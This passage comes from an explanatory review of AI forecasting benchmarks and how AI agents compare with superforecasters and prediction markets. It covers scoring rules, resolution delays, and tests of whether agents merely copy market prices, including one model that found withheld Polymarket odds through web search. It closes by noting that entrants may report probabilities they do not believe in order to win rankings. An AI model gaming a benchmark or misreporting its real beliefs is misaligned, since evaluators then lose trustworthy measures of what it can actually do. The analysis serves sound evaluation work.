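A new entry appears on ForecastBench's Tournament leaderboard 50 days after its first forecasts. GPT-5, for example, first took part on 31 August 2025 and was due to appear on 20 October. Bastani and colleagues chose this delay because their analysis showed that rankings took about that long to become reliable. Rankings can still change substantially after 50 days, and for market questions the same analysis found that only about 70% of the entries in the top quarter stay there.

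The institute also has a preliminary leaderboard for teams that want an earlier result. It uses only data-series questions and lists an entry once at least 225 of them have resolved, typically after about ten days.

Because of these delays, an entry's first ForecastBench ranking on data series depends entirely on forecasts of up to a month, even though most of the forecasts submitted have longer horizons. Entrants make up to eight forecasts on each series, at horizons of 7, 30, 90, 180 and 365 days and of three, five and ten years. After 50 days, only the 7-day and 30-day forecasts have come due.

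In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the Tournament leaderboard, though the human forecasts dated from 2024. The institute planned to run a new survey of superforecasters and add questions about ranges of values in the autumn.

### How scores depend on the questions

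Forecasting ability varies by subject, so a benchmark's mix of questions affects its results. For *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) collected about 10,000 questions from forecasting sites and prediction markets, covering January to July 2025. After removing unusable ones, such as "Daily coinflip", they had 392. They tested four models on 150 of these, 25 from each of six subjects.

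Without news, the models answered 84% to 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly, but only 40% to 56% of the finance questions and 48% to 60% of the sports questions. They may have understood geopolitics better, or they may have benefited from the fact that questions about dramatic international events often resolve No, which lets a cautious forecaster get many right without knowing much. Comparing the scores with the base rate for each subject would help to separate the two explanations.

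The Brier scores in this study are less reliable than the accuracy figures. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. If it had given each of its answers a probability above 50%, its score could not have been worse than 0.34, even with probabilities near 50% when it was right and 100% when it was wrong. The prompt asked for an answer and a confidence, so when the model answered No, its confidence in No may have been scored as the probability of Yes.

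Karkar and Chopra then gave the models up to ten news excerpts per question. All four improved on finance, but three did worse on entertainment, with DeepSeek-R1 falling from 68% to 40%. One model had to predict whether applications for MATS would open in March. Without news, it assumed MATS was an academic programme and correctly answered Yes. It changed its answer to No after reading excerpts that were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show. With only 25 questions per subject, each answer changes accuracy by four percentage points, so the smaller changes could easily be chance.

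FutureX sorts its questions by type into four levels, which count for 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the total score. Questions in the first level offer a few choices, while those in the second offer many, of which several may be correct. The third and fourth levels require open answers, such as a ranking or a number, and the fourth contains the questions whose answers usually change more from day to day.

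Numerical answers get partial credit for being close. If the true value is $Y$, the forecast is $\hat{Y}$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the value over the past seven days, the score is

$$\max\left(0,\;1-\left(\frac{Y-\hat{Y}}{\sigma}\right)^2\right).$$

With a standard deviation of 5, a forecast that misses by 3 scores 0.64, and one that misses by 5 or more scores zero. None of FutureX's scoring rules uses a probability, so the benchmark can show how often an agent's best guess is right or nearly right, but not whether the agent is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong.

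In the first results, from July and August 2025, a ByteDance model without search beat several search agents on the two easier levels. Grok-4 with search did best on the two harder levels, which carry 70% of the weight, so it also came first overall. On the hardest level, most models rarely scored any points.

Agents have since improved a great deal. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) tested several systems, including its own, Milkyway, on FutureX questions from the third week of March 2026. Milkyway can save what it learns about a question and use it when it returns to that question before the outcome is known. The scores collected in Wizwand's *Future Prediction on FUTUREX March 2026 Week 3 slice* show that the systems' ranking depends a lot on the difficulty level of the questions.

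| System, all using GPT-5.4 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milkyway | 71.4 | 82.3 | 63.1 | 45.9 | 60.9 |
| MiroFlow | 64.3 | 72.8 | 59.5 | 46.8 | 57.5 |
| Flash-Searcher | 62.8 | 60.6 | 45.6 | 33.2 | 45.3 |

Milkyway came first overall and MiroFlow second, but MiroFlow was slightly ahead on the hardest level and would have come first if FutureX counted only that level. All three systems used the same model, so the 15-point range between them must come from the surrounding software or from chance. The test lasted only one week, and the gap between the top two on Level 1 is as large as one question would produce in a set of 14.

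Prophet Arena's published results are older. On events that resolved before 11 October 2025, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market 0.187, each with a margin of error of about 0.006. GPT-5 could see the market's prices, and these scores can't show whether it would do as well on subjects that Kalshi's traders neglect.

### The cost of waiting

FutureX uses a one-week forecasting window as a compromise. A one-day window would give results sooner, but there would be fewer suitable questions and scores would vary more from day to day. A 100-day window would allow more kinds of questions but delay the results. The developers also see an advantage in delay, because teams can't adjust an agent to its scores until the results arrive.

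Waiting for questions to resolve is mostly a burden for a team trying to improve its system, and Chai and colleagues cite it as the main constraint on live benchmarks. The team can compare the old and new versions of an agent on the same questions only if it thought of the change before those questions closed.

Evaluators cannot rerun a live test on the same evidence, because the questions have resolved by the time a new model comes out. Prophet Arena gives every model the same evidence, which makes models comparable at the time of the test, but a later model may have learned the outcomes in training. ForecastBench statistically adjusts scores for question difficulty so that it can compare models that answered different questions.

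Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, reran questions from FutureX and two benchmarks of web research to compare two forecasting methods. They collected one set of evidence for each question and gave it to both methods. In one, the model read everything and forecast directly. In the other, it judged each piece of evidence separately, and a formula combined the judgments. With GPT-5.4-mini, the second method raised the FutureX score from 64.6 to 72.2. Because the evidence was the same, better searching can't explain the gain. The rerun lacked the main protection of a live test, so they had to restrict the evidence by date and choose models with suitable training cutoffs, as in any backtest.

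They also split a subset of the questions by the time between collecting the evidence and learning the answer. The second method's advantage grew from 6.8 points at 7 days to 11.9 points at 60 days. If that pattern holds more widely, a benchmark limited to one week would understate the value of some improvements, so a developer who relied on it might discard them.

Long-range forecasts are the hardest to test live because the models that made them will be long out of date by the time the forecasts can be scored. FutureX does not include them. ForecastBench does, but the three-year forecasts from its July 2024 round cannot be scored until July 2027, and the ten-year forecasts cannot be scored until 2034.

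## Telling a forecast from a copied market price

Even in a live test, an agent that can search the web may find the crowd's forecast and simply repeat it.

Paleka and colleagues give an example from Manifold, where people had been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. They had also been explaining their bets. If a model has seen those forecasts, it is circular to claim that it matches the crowd.

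An agent can legitimately use a market price, though, as human forecasters do. ForecastBench showed superforecasters the same kind of prices as the models, and Dominus quotes one who thought the current price of 36% was about right. Anyone who needs the best available probability should want a forecaster to consider the price, just as they would want it to consider a poll. But using prices makes the agent's score harder to interpret. A company that wants to know whether its main supplier will miss a delivery has no market to consult, so an agent that scored well by repeating prices may be useless to it.

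### What seeing the price is worth

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues noticed that GPT-4.5, released that February, led on market questions on ForecastBench's Tournament leaderboard, ahead of several newer models. The prompt for this leaderboard includes a market price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. It gave exactly the displayed price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. A high correlation alone would be weaker evidence of copying than the exact matches, because any two good forecasters will give low probabilities to much the same events.

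ForecastBench also runs some of its own models twice on the same questions, with and without the market price. Dominus compared 2,916 pairs of these forecasts from 30 runs. The price improved the score in 29 of the runs, by a median of about 16 points on the Brier Index. The models' median index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it.

Those two medians correspond to Brier scores of about 0.235 and 0.102, a difference of 0.13. The benefit was smaller in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026), which examined 46 pairs of model set-ups from the July 2024 round. Showing models the price moved their forecasts toward it and improved the Brier score for all 17 underlying models, but the median improvement was only 0.033.

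The gain was even smaller for a stronger system. Alur and colleagues tested their forecaster on 76 market questions from ForecastBench, with and without search and with and without the market price. The table gives the Brier scores, where lower is better.

| | Price hidden | Price shown |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The market price alone scored 0.096. Without search, the system would have done better by returning the displayed price unchanged, but with search it beat the price even when the price was hidden. Search improved the score by 0.031 without the price and by 0.028 with it. This small difference gives little support to Alur and colleagues' conclusion that showing prices greatly reduces the value of search, an effect that might explain why earlier studies found search useless.

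### The copier line

In August 2026, Dominus worked out what an entry would score on ForecastBench's market questions if it submitted the price it was shown. He called this score the copier line.

A forecast that matches the market price on the due date gets an adjusted score of zero. The leaderboard software converted that score to an index of 72.26, using the average difficulty at the time, 0.07694.

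The price in the prompt is ten days older and slightly less accurate. On the 3,175 resolved questions for which Dominus had both prices, the older one scored 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767, a difference of 0.00759 before rounding. Adding this penalty gives the score for copying the displayed price:

$$100\left(1-\sqrt{0.07694+0.00759}\right) = 70.93$$

This follows from the index formula that Kučinskas and colleagues published, and Bastani and colleagues confirm the ten-day gap. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored 70.93 or lower. Superforecasters scored 75.6, and the top system on market questions, from the company Cassi AI, scored 76.6.

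An agent with web access can copy a better price than the one in its prompt. Teams may use any method and submit at any time on the due date, so they can enter the prices they find that day. An agent that looks up live prices should come close to the 72.26 line, although Dominus calls that line unreachable by copying because nobody was shown the due-date price. For agents that search, 72.26 is therefore the safer line to judge against. Of the 273 entries, 239 were at or below it.

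Dominus also tested whether each entry's difference from the market could be due to chance. He took 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, including many not on the leaderboard, and repeatedly resampled each entry's questions to see how much its average adjusted score varied. With so many tests, some entries will look better or worse than the market by luck, so he used a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

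Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price the entries were shown, but the adjusted score uses the due-date price, which is more accurate. An entry that copied the displayed price would score about 0.008 worse, on average, than the due-date price. Some of the 442 may therefore have done no worse than the price they saw, and a few entries might have beaten it in a direct comparison.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Taken individually, their leads of 0.022 and 0.017 in Brier score were statistically significant (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus thinks it is fair to read these two results without correcting for multiple tests, because other people had singled out both forecasters before he ran his tests. That argument works for the superforecasters, who were ForecastBench's human baseline from the start, but it is weaker for Cassi's system,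 which the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out for its high score on the same leaderboard.

### Copying or agreeing

Whether an agent scores above or below the copier line doesn't show whether it copied the market price, so Dominus also counted how often entries came within half a percentage point of a market price. One anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard did so on 67% of its questions, and another on 58%.

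He warns that this resemblance doesn't prove copying. Many market questions are nearly settled, and two forecasters working separately could easily both answer 1%. Outside teams don't publish their prompts, and the paired runs cover only ForecastBench's own models. An earlier Cassi entry was called "ensemble_2_crowdadj", which suggests an adjustment involving a crowd forecast, but a file name is weak evidence of how a system works. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected in July 2026 that nobody had examined whether the leading systems forecast independently. Their developers could find out by running each system twice, once with every source of market odds blocked.

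### Hiding the price

The most direct way to tell a forecast from a copied market price is to hide the price from the agent. A good score then shows that the agent can estimate probabilities accurately from other evidence, as it must when no market exists.

An agent that can search may find the market price even if the prompt leaves it out. *Round P2yZarkJ* (2026), a page from an online project that compares models with Polymarket, shows an example. On 22 June 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash had to forecast whether Iran would agree to end uranium enrichment by the end of the month. The project hadn't given the model the price, but the model found Polymarket odds of 5% to 6% on the web, cited them among its reasons and answered 8%. The project recorded a market price of 54%, so the odds the model found were probably out of date or for a different question.

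Alur and colleagues blocked the websites of the largest prediction markets. A system could still find the odds quoted in news articles or infer a probability from other markets. Good Judgment describes a test by the *Financial Times* in which an AI system forecast US interest-rate decisions about as well as the market. Before the September 2025 decision, the system gave two starting points for its forecast, Polymarket and CME FedWatch, which derives probabilities from the prices of interest-rate futures. Blocking prediction markets would have removed only Polymarket.

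Good Judgment contrasts this with its superforecasters, who were certain of a rate cut that September while the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but on a single decision, a forecast of 100% beats one of 92% by only 0.0064 in Brier score. It would take many such decisions to show that the superforecasters could tell when the market was wrong.

### Showing the price and scoring the improvement

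Paleka and colleagues propose giving every agent the market price, rather than hiding it, and measuring how much the agent's forecast improves on that price. Agents then have the same incentive as human traders, who also see the price and gain only by beating it. Evaluators also no longer need to police the agents' searches.

The obvious way to measure improvement is to subtract the forecaster's Brier score from the market's. Let $m_i$ be the market price on question $i$, $p_i$ the forecast and $y_i$ the outcome. The improvement is

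$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(m_i-y_i)^2-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

As Vaticinus Research points out, the first term is the same for every forecaster who answers the same questions. Subtracting therefore shows which forecasters beat the market but doesn't change their ranking. If every model is worse than the market, the one that best copies the price still comes first. That happened in ForecastBench's July 2024 round, where the price scored 0.069, better than all 130 model set-ups. The top set-up was GPT-4o with the price in its prompt, and 14 of the top 15 had been given the price.

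Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems itself, prefers to ask whether a forecast adds information to the price. It fits one statistical model that predicts outcomes from the price alone and another that uses both the price and the forecast. The measure is the average gain in logarithmic score, whose total over all questions is written $LL$:

$$\Delta LL=\frac{1}{N}\left[LL(y\mid m,p)-LL(y\mid m)\right]$$

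A copied market price adds no information and gets a gain of zero. Adding any second input improves the fit slightly by chance, so Vaticinus Research subtracts the expected improvement, $1/(2N)$.

Across 25 rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, the models' average gain was about 0.001, with no sign of an increase in newer models. The 23 superforecasters who had answered enough questions gained about 0.09. A gain of 0.09 would raise a 70% probability on the actual outcome to about 77%, while a gain of 0.001 would barely change it. When Vaticinus Research scored both groups on the same 56 questions, the difference was 0.087, with a wide 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.177.

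Most of those models had no search tools, so the result is weak evidence about agents. Outside teams' systems, many of which do their own research, averaged 0.004, but that lead nearly vanished when Vaticinus Research removed the teams' best round. The measure is also too noisy to rank individual models. When Vaticinus Research split the questions into random halves, the two halves gave almost unrelated rankings.

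A searching agent may have more to add to the market price. In the larger backtest, Alur and colleagues' system had trailed the market. They then blended its 1,610 forecasts with the market prices, choosing the weights that best fit the outcomes. The best blend gave the system about one third of the weight and scored 0.106, better than the market's 0.111. A forecaster can therefore be worse than the market and still add information that the price lacks. However, this was a backtest, so leaked answers could also have caused the improvement.

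*Forecasting Future Language* (2026) built this kind of updating into the prompt by giving models the market price and asking them to revise it using relevant text. The questions came from "mention markets", where people bet on whether a speaker will use a particular word. A cautious mix of the market price and the revised forecast consistently beat the price alone.

On all these measures, an agent earns credit only for finding errors in the market. An agent that independently arrives at the market's probability gets none, even though it would be very useful for questions that have no market. The scores therefore can't be used to distinguish an excellent forecaster whose forecasts match the market's from an agent that copies the price.

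### Asking questions that have no market

Evaluators can also ask questions before a crowd has formed an opinion. In the Metaculus tournament described in *FutureEval Spring Results*, a new question opened every two hours and closed after 90 minutes, which left little time for a crowd forecast to form on the site. But an agent can still find a similar question elsewhere, and there usually is one for important events.

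Questions generated from data series are less likely to have their own market, but for some, an agent can get a forecast from a closely related one. For example, it could use futures prices to predict next month's interest rate. The best questions for this test are about subjects that few people bet on, such as local politics or a company's internal deadlines. Good scores on these questions would be the most direct evidence that an agent can forecast without relying on a crowd's predictions. However, evaluators would have no market baseline for comparison, so they would have to use base rates or pay people to forecast.

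### Trading for profit

Paleka and colleagues recommend live trading for profit as the final test of a forecasting system. An agent whose forecast matches the market price has no reason to trade. To make money, it must forecast something different from the market price and be right by enough to cover its costs.

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models could search the web, keep notes and trade every 15 to 45 minutes. All six lost between 16% and 31% of their starting capital. On Polymarket, where they started four weeks later and could trade in any market on the site, they lost about 1% on average.

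These losses reflect trading decisions and the way positions were valued, as well as forecasting. A trader with accurate probabilities can still lose by betting too much on one event or selling too early. Zhang and colleagues also valued open positions at the price the agent could get by selling immediately. This is usually below the purchase price, so a new position usually starts with a small loss.

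Fees can also keep a better forecast from earning a profit. The instructions for trading agents in *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) give Kalshi's fee for an immediate trade as 7% of $c(1-c)$, where $c$ is the price in dollars. For a contract that costs 50 cents and pays $1 if the event happens, the fee is 1.75 cents, so the buyer profits on average only if the true probability is above 51.75%. A forecaster who correctly puts the chance at 51% knows more than the market but can't profit by buying immediately. The fee is only 0.44 cents for an order that waits for another trader to accept it, but that order may never be filled.

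An exchange's rules can also let traders profit in ways that have little to do with forecasting. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) calculated what investors would have earned by trading on various election forecasts. On the exchange PredictIt, fees and limits on bet size kept some prices below the full dollar, so an investor could profit from the gap without forecasting better than anyone else.

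The same study found that an agent could have profited by copying one market's prices and trading on another. An investor who treated Polymarket's prices as the true probabilities and traded against Kalshi would have earned 73 cents per dollar on the national presidential contest, before fees. The same strategy would have lost money on races for governor, where trusting Kalshi's prices and trading against Polymarket would have earned 23 cents per dollar. None of the poll-based forecasting models would have made money against Kalshi in the presidential contests.

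## Comparing agents with the best human forecasters

For questions without a market, the natural standard is the best human forecasters, but no group of them could answer 500 new questions every two weeks for years. ForecastBench surveyed its superforecasters once, in July 2024, and uses statistics to compare their answers with agents' current forecasts. Metaculus pays professional forecasters to answer some of the same questions as the agents in FutureEval, its series of tournaments. In 2026, both benchmarks reported that they could no longer find a statistically clear gap between the best agents and the best people.

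### The parity finding of July 2026

Thirty-nine superforecasters gave ForecastBench their forecasts on 21 July 2024, according to Dominus. AI entries have since answered up to 3,076 resolved market questions, none of which the superforecasters answered. The leaderboard therefore compares the two groups using difficulty-adjusted scores. On market questions, these scores measure how much each group beat the market price.

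In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues found that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model. In a survey the Forecasting Research Institute published in early 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score in 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. AI systems matched the superforecasters on data-series questions in May 2026, and a system from Cassi AI passed them on market questions at the end of June. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on each, and has one model weigh the forecasts of several others.

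On 16 July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the overall score. For each system, it tested the hypothesis that the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for a Google DeepMind entry. A p-value of 0.41 means that if the two sides were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before concluding that a gap is real.

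The institute cautioned that its human forecasts dated from 2024, that extrapolating from them becomes less reliable with time, and that scores could still shift as more questions resolved. It also noted that the margins of error overlapped so much that the results fitted parity better than a lead for AI.

On the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only data series, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters, but such leads have been lost before. Good Judgment noted that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters there in March 2026, and that three of them had fallen below by mid-April as more questions resolved.

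### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment replied eight days after the announcement. The company sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses, so it could lose customers if people believe software forecasts equally well.

Its main objection was that the institute had measured constantly improving systems against a single snapshot of human performance. That is true, but the direction of any bias is unclear. Superforecasters may do better now than in 2024, partly because good forecasters have begun to use AI for research. But if market prices have become more accurate since 2024, it is harder for an agent today to beat them by the same margin, which would favour the old human score.

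Good Judgment also objected that the superforecasters hardly updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although research on superforecasting has found that teams do better than individuals. It estimated that about eight people answered each question on average, whereas even a basic commercial job gets at least 16, who can also revise their forecasts as news arrives. The baseline therefore falls short of the best that people can do. But ForecastBench uses the median of the group's forecasts, which removes many individual errors, and agents also get only one forecast on each market question.

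Another complaint is that the superforecasters saw the data-series questions for the first time in 2024, while developers now know the templates and sources and can tune their systems to them. This could explain part of the agents' success on data series. It is a weaker explanation for Cassi's lead on market questions, which come from other platforms and change from round to round.

Good Judgment answers that some market questions are really data questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record or whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. A database can settle both, but they aren't equally easy to forecast from data. The temperature question depends mostly on a well-measured trend, while the football question also depends on injuries, team selection and how far each team gets.

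Some superforecasters in the institute's survey also warned that, with new AI entries every two weeks, one would eventually pass the human score by luck.

The institute had already conceded in its July announcement that the baseline was old, and Dominus found that the mix of easy and hard market questions hardly affected the superforecasters' score. Neither point shows how superforecasters would do on today's questions.

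The institute planned a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. On 19 November, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote about his recent conversations with people at the institute in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, and he still cited the July finding. Good Judgment expects little from another one-off survey, because its results would immediately start to go out of date. It wants a continuous public competition in which people and agents update their forecasts on questions that decision-makers have asked.

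Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared superforecasters' and Polymarket's forecasts for 16 races from the day before the election. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.086 and Polymarket's was 0.101, assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. The superforecasters would still have scored better if she lost.

However, the results of 16 races in one election are far from independent. The superforecasters gave the Democrats better chances than Polymarket did in Iowa, Ohio, Michigan and Kansas, and the Democrats won all four. A single correct judgment about the national mood could explain much of the superforecasters' lead over Polymarket. The comparison also didn't include any AI agents.

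### How FutureEval matches people and bots

FutureEval avoids the extrapolation by giving agents and human forecasters the same questions at about the same time. Metaculus calls the agents in its tournaments "bots" and its professional forecasters "Pros". It chooses Pros for their record on the platform and for explaining their reasoning clearly, so they are similar to the superforecasters but not the same group.

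The series began in the third quarter of 2024, when Metaculus paid ten Pros to answer 100 of the more than 300 questions in a bot tournament. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* explains that the payment was meant to make sure the questions got enough human attention. The questions included new ones and existing Metaculus questions that staff had changed to resolve within the quarter.

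The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, 99 of which were shared with the human forecasters. Metaculus drew the shared questions at random from each week's upcoming list, with some adjustments to spread them out. Of the 99, 63 had yes-or-no answers, 27 asked for a number and nine were multiple choice. The tournament's questions included whether Anthropic would be a designated supply-chain risk on 1 May, what petrol would cost in the United States in April, and where March would rank among the warmest on record.

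The Pros had three days for each question. They could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments, which answers part of Good Judgment's objection about teamwork. The bots had 90 minutes at the end of those three days. Neither side could see the other's forecasts, and only the last forecast before the question closed counted.

Metaculus then combined each side into a team. For yes-or-no questions, the team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts, and for numerical questions it is the average of their probability distributions. The Pro team has all ten Pros, and the bot team has the ten bots with the highest total scores on the questions the Pros did not answer. Choosing the ten best on the shared questions would have favoured bots that were lucky on them.

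The head-to-head score compares the probability $b$ that the bot team gave to the actual outcome with the probability $h$ that the Pro team gave to it:

$$100\,\ln\frac{b}{h}$$

If the Pros give an event a 70% chance, the bots give it 60%, and it happens, the bots score −15.4. If the bots instead give it 80%, they score 13.4. The final result is the average over all questions both teams answered, and zero means the teams did equally well.

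The score is logarithmic, so a confident mistake lowers it sharply. If the bots give a 1% chance to an event that happens and the Pros give it 5%, the bots score −161 on that question. That one question lowers their average over 99 questions by 1.6 points, which is more than the gap between the teams in spring 2026.

### From a clear lead to almost none

The Pros have had the better average in all six seasons in which they took part.

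| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The Pros' clearest win over the bots was in the second quarter of 2025, for which Metaculus reported a one-sided p-value of 0.00001. The score for that quarter means that where the Pros gave the actual outcome a 70% probability, the bots typically gave it about 57%. With a score of −0.26, the bots would give it 69.8%.

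The bots improved between that season and spring 2026 by far more than chance would likely explain. Their forecasts also became much more like the Pros'. The intervals imply that the standard deviation of the score on individual questions fell from about 42 to about 18.

In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap. The last interval in the table is derived from this value. The change since spring was also well within the range expected by chance (p = 0.784). The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score but less precise.

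These figures describe a small selection of bots. In summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. In spring the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, according to the *FutureEval Spring Results*. The best bots also do much more than ask a strong model one question. Metaculus enters simple bots that search the news and use a fixed prompt. The best of these came second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, but only 18th of 173 in spring 2026.

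When Metaculus ranked Pros and bots individually in spring 2026, nine of the ten Pros finished ahead of every bot. In summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten. These rankings are less reliable than the team result because luck can move one person or bot several places. But the bots had more chances of a lucky high finish because there were far more of them.

The spring ranking also offers a rough check on ForecastBench. A bot named cassi, presumably from the company whose system leads ForecastBench, came 14th, behind all ten Pros. This is surprising because that system has matched the median of a group of superforecasters, and a group's median usually beats most of its members. Luck could explain this, since cassi's average was within the margin of error of most Pros' scores. The ForecastBench entry may also be a better system, since it dates from May, after the spring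 tournament had closed.

The Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the shared questions in spring. If both sides were equally likely to win each question, a split this uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. The Pros were usually only a little closer to the truth, though, and the bots often won by more when they did win, so they made up most of the difference on fewer questions. Someone who needs many routine forecasts might care more about how often each side wins, while someone who fears a large error might care more about the margins.

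The bots scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and 3.47 on numerical ones. ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, so the bots would have done slightly worse in a comparison limited to that format. The samples are too small to show that the type of question matters.

### Why no clear gap is not the same as equality

A test can fail to find a gap between agents and human forecasters either because none exists or because the test has too few questions to detect it. After five questions, almost any two competent forecasters would be statistically indistinguishable. Metaculus makes this point about its own spring result and does not call that result a tie.

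To show that two forecasters are about equal, researchers decide in advance the largest gap they would consider unimportant. They then check whether the data rule out a larger one, conventionally by requiring the entire 90% interval for the gap to lie within the chosen limits.

A limit of 5 points is about the difference between giving the actual outcome 70% and giving it 66.6%. With that limit, the teams would pass in spring 2026, where the 90% interval runs from about −4.3 to 1.8. They would narrowly fail in summer, where the interval runs from about −5.6 to 5.0, although the measured gap was smaller. The spring result is therefore better evidence of near-equality. With a limit of 2 points, the teams would fail in both seasons.

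The Pros' unbroken run of wins also does not show that they are still ahead. Only the last two seasons involved agents close to today's, and if the two teams were equally good, the Pros would win both seasons a quarter of the time. If the true gap were 1.25 points and scores varied as much as they did in spring, Metaculus would need about 1,650 shared questions for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. At 100 questions a season, that would take more than 16 seasons, and the agents would have changed long before then.

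ForecastBench has the same problem on market questions. Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is only about 0.005 in Brier score, and given the margins of error that Dominus calculated, the true difference could be anything from about 0.03 in Cassi's favour to about 0.02 in the superforecasters' favour. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved, so collecting more AI forecasts can't make the comparison much more precise, but a new round with superforecasters could.

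The two designs therefore support different conclusions. FutureEval shows that a team of the best bots has come close to a team of Pros on questions that resolve within a few months. Its comparison doesn't depend on an estimate of question difficulty, but it uses only about 100 shared questions each season, none of them long-range. ForecastBench has many more AI forecasts and will eventually cover horizons of years. Its results show that the leading systems' adjusted scores are similar to those of superforecasters in 2024. To conclude that the systems match superforecasters today, one also has to assume that the adjustment works across two years and that the human baseline hasn't changed.

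### The Metaculus Cup

People and bots also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, the platform's most popular tournament for human forecasters. Bots may enter but can't win prizes. In June 2025 the best bot came 25th. In the next contest, a bot from the British company Mantic came eighth of 549, the first time a bot had placed in the top ten, according to a press report relayed in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025).

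Bots did better still in 2026. People took the first two places in the spring Cup and a bot from Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places. A bot called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of two people with 621 and 588.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) describes the kind of research that helps. For one Cup question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from files published by Ethiopia's election board. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, wrote a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close, but he compares the Cup to an exhibition match and doesn't treat it as proof that they are equal.

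Its ranks are hard to interpret. A Cup has only about 50 or 60 questions, so luck has a large effect. Most entrants are also amateurs, and many answer only a few questions. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, reports that one of Metaculus's simple bots, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. But only 54 entrants had answered more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot also ranked 33rd among them, in the lower half.

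The Cup can therefore show that a bot is able to finish among the leaders of a large field, but not that bots as a group match the best people, because the human entrants weren't a group chosen to represent the best and paid to answer every question.

### Questions outside the comparison

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions. He estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these systems. Traditional questions also leave out much of what decision-makers want to know.

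One omission is conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to believed AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, and the institute was working on a new test.

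Even a good conditional forecast may not show the effect of a decision. A bad economy could help the opposition win an election and then continue, so an opposition victory would predict a bad economy without causing it. Real events don't show what would have happened otherwise, so the institute is testing agents on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and compare the results.

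An agent can also match the best human forecasters and still be inaccurate. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI did solve one, so an agent that gave the same forecast as the superforecasters would have had a Brier score of 0.90 on that question.

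## How chance and contest rules distort rankings

Leaderboards rank forecasters by score, and developers compete for the top places. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting honestly. But a forecaster who wants to come first may have a better chance if it gambles by reporting probabilities it doesn't believe.

### Playing for first place

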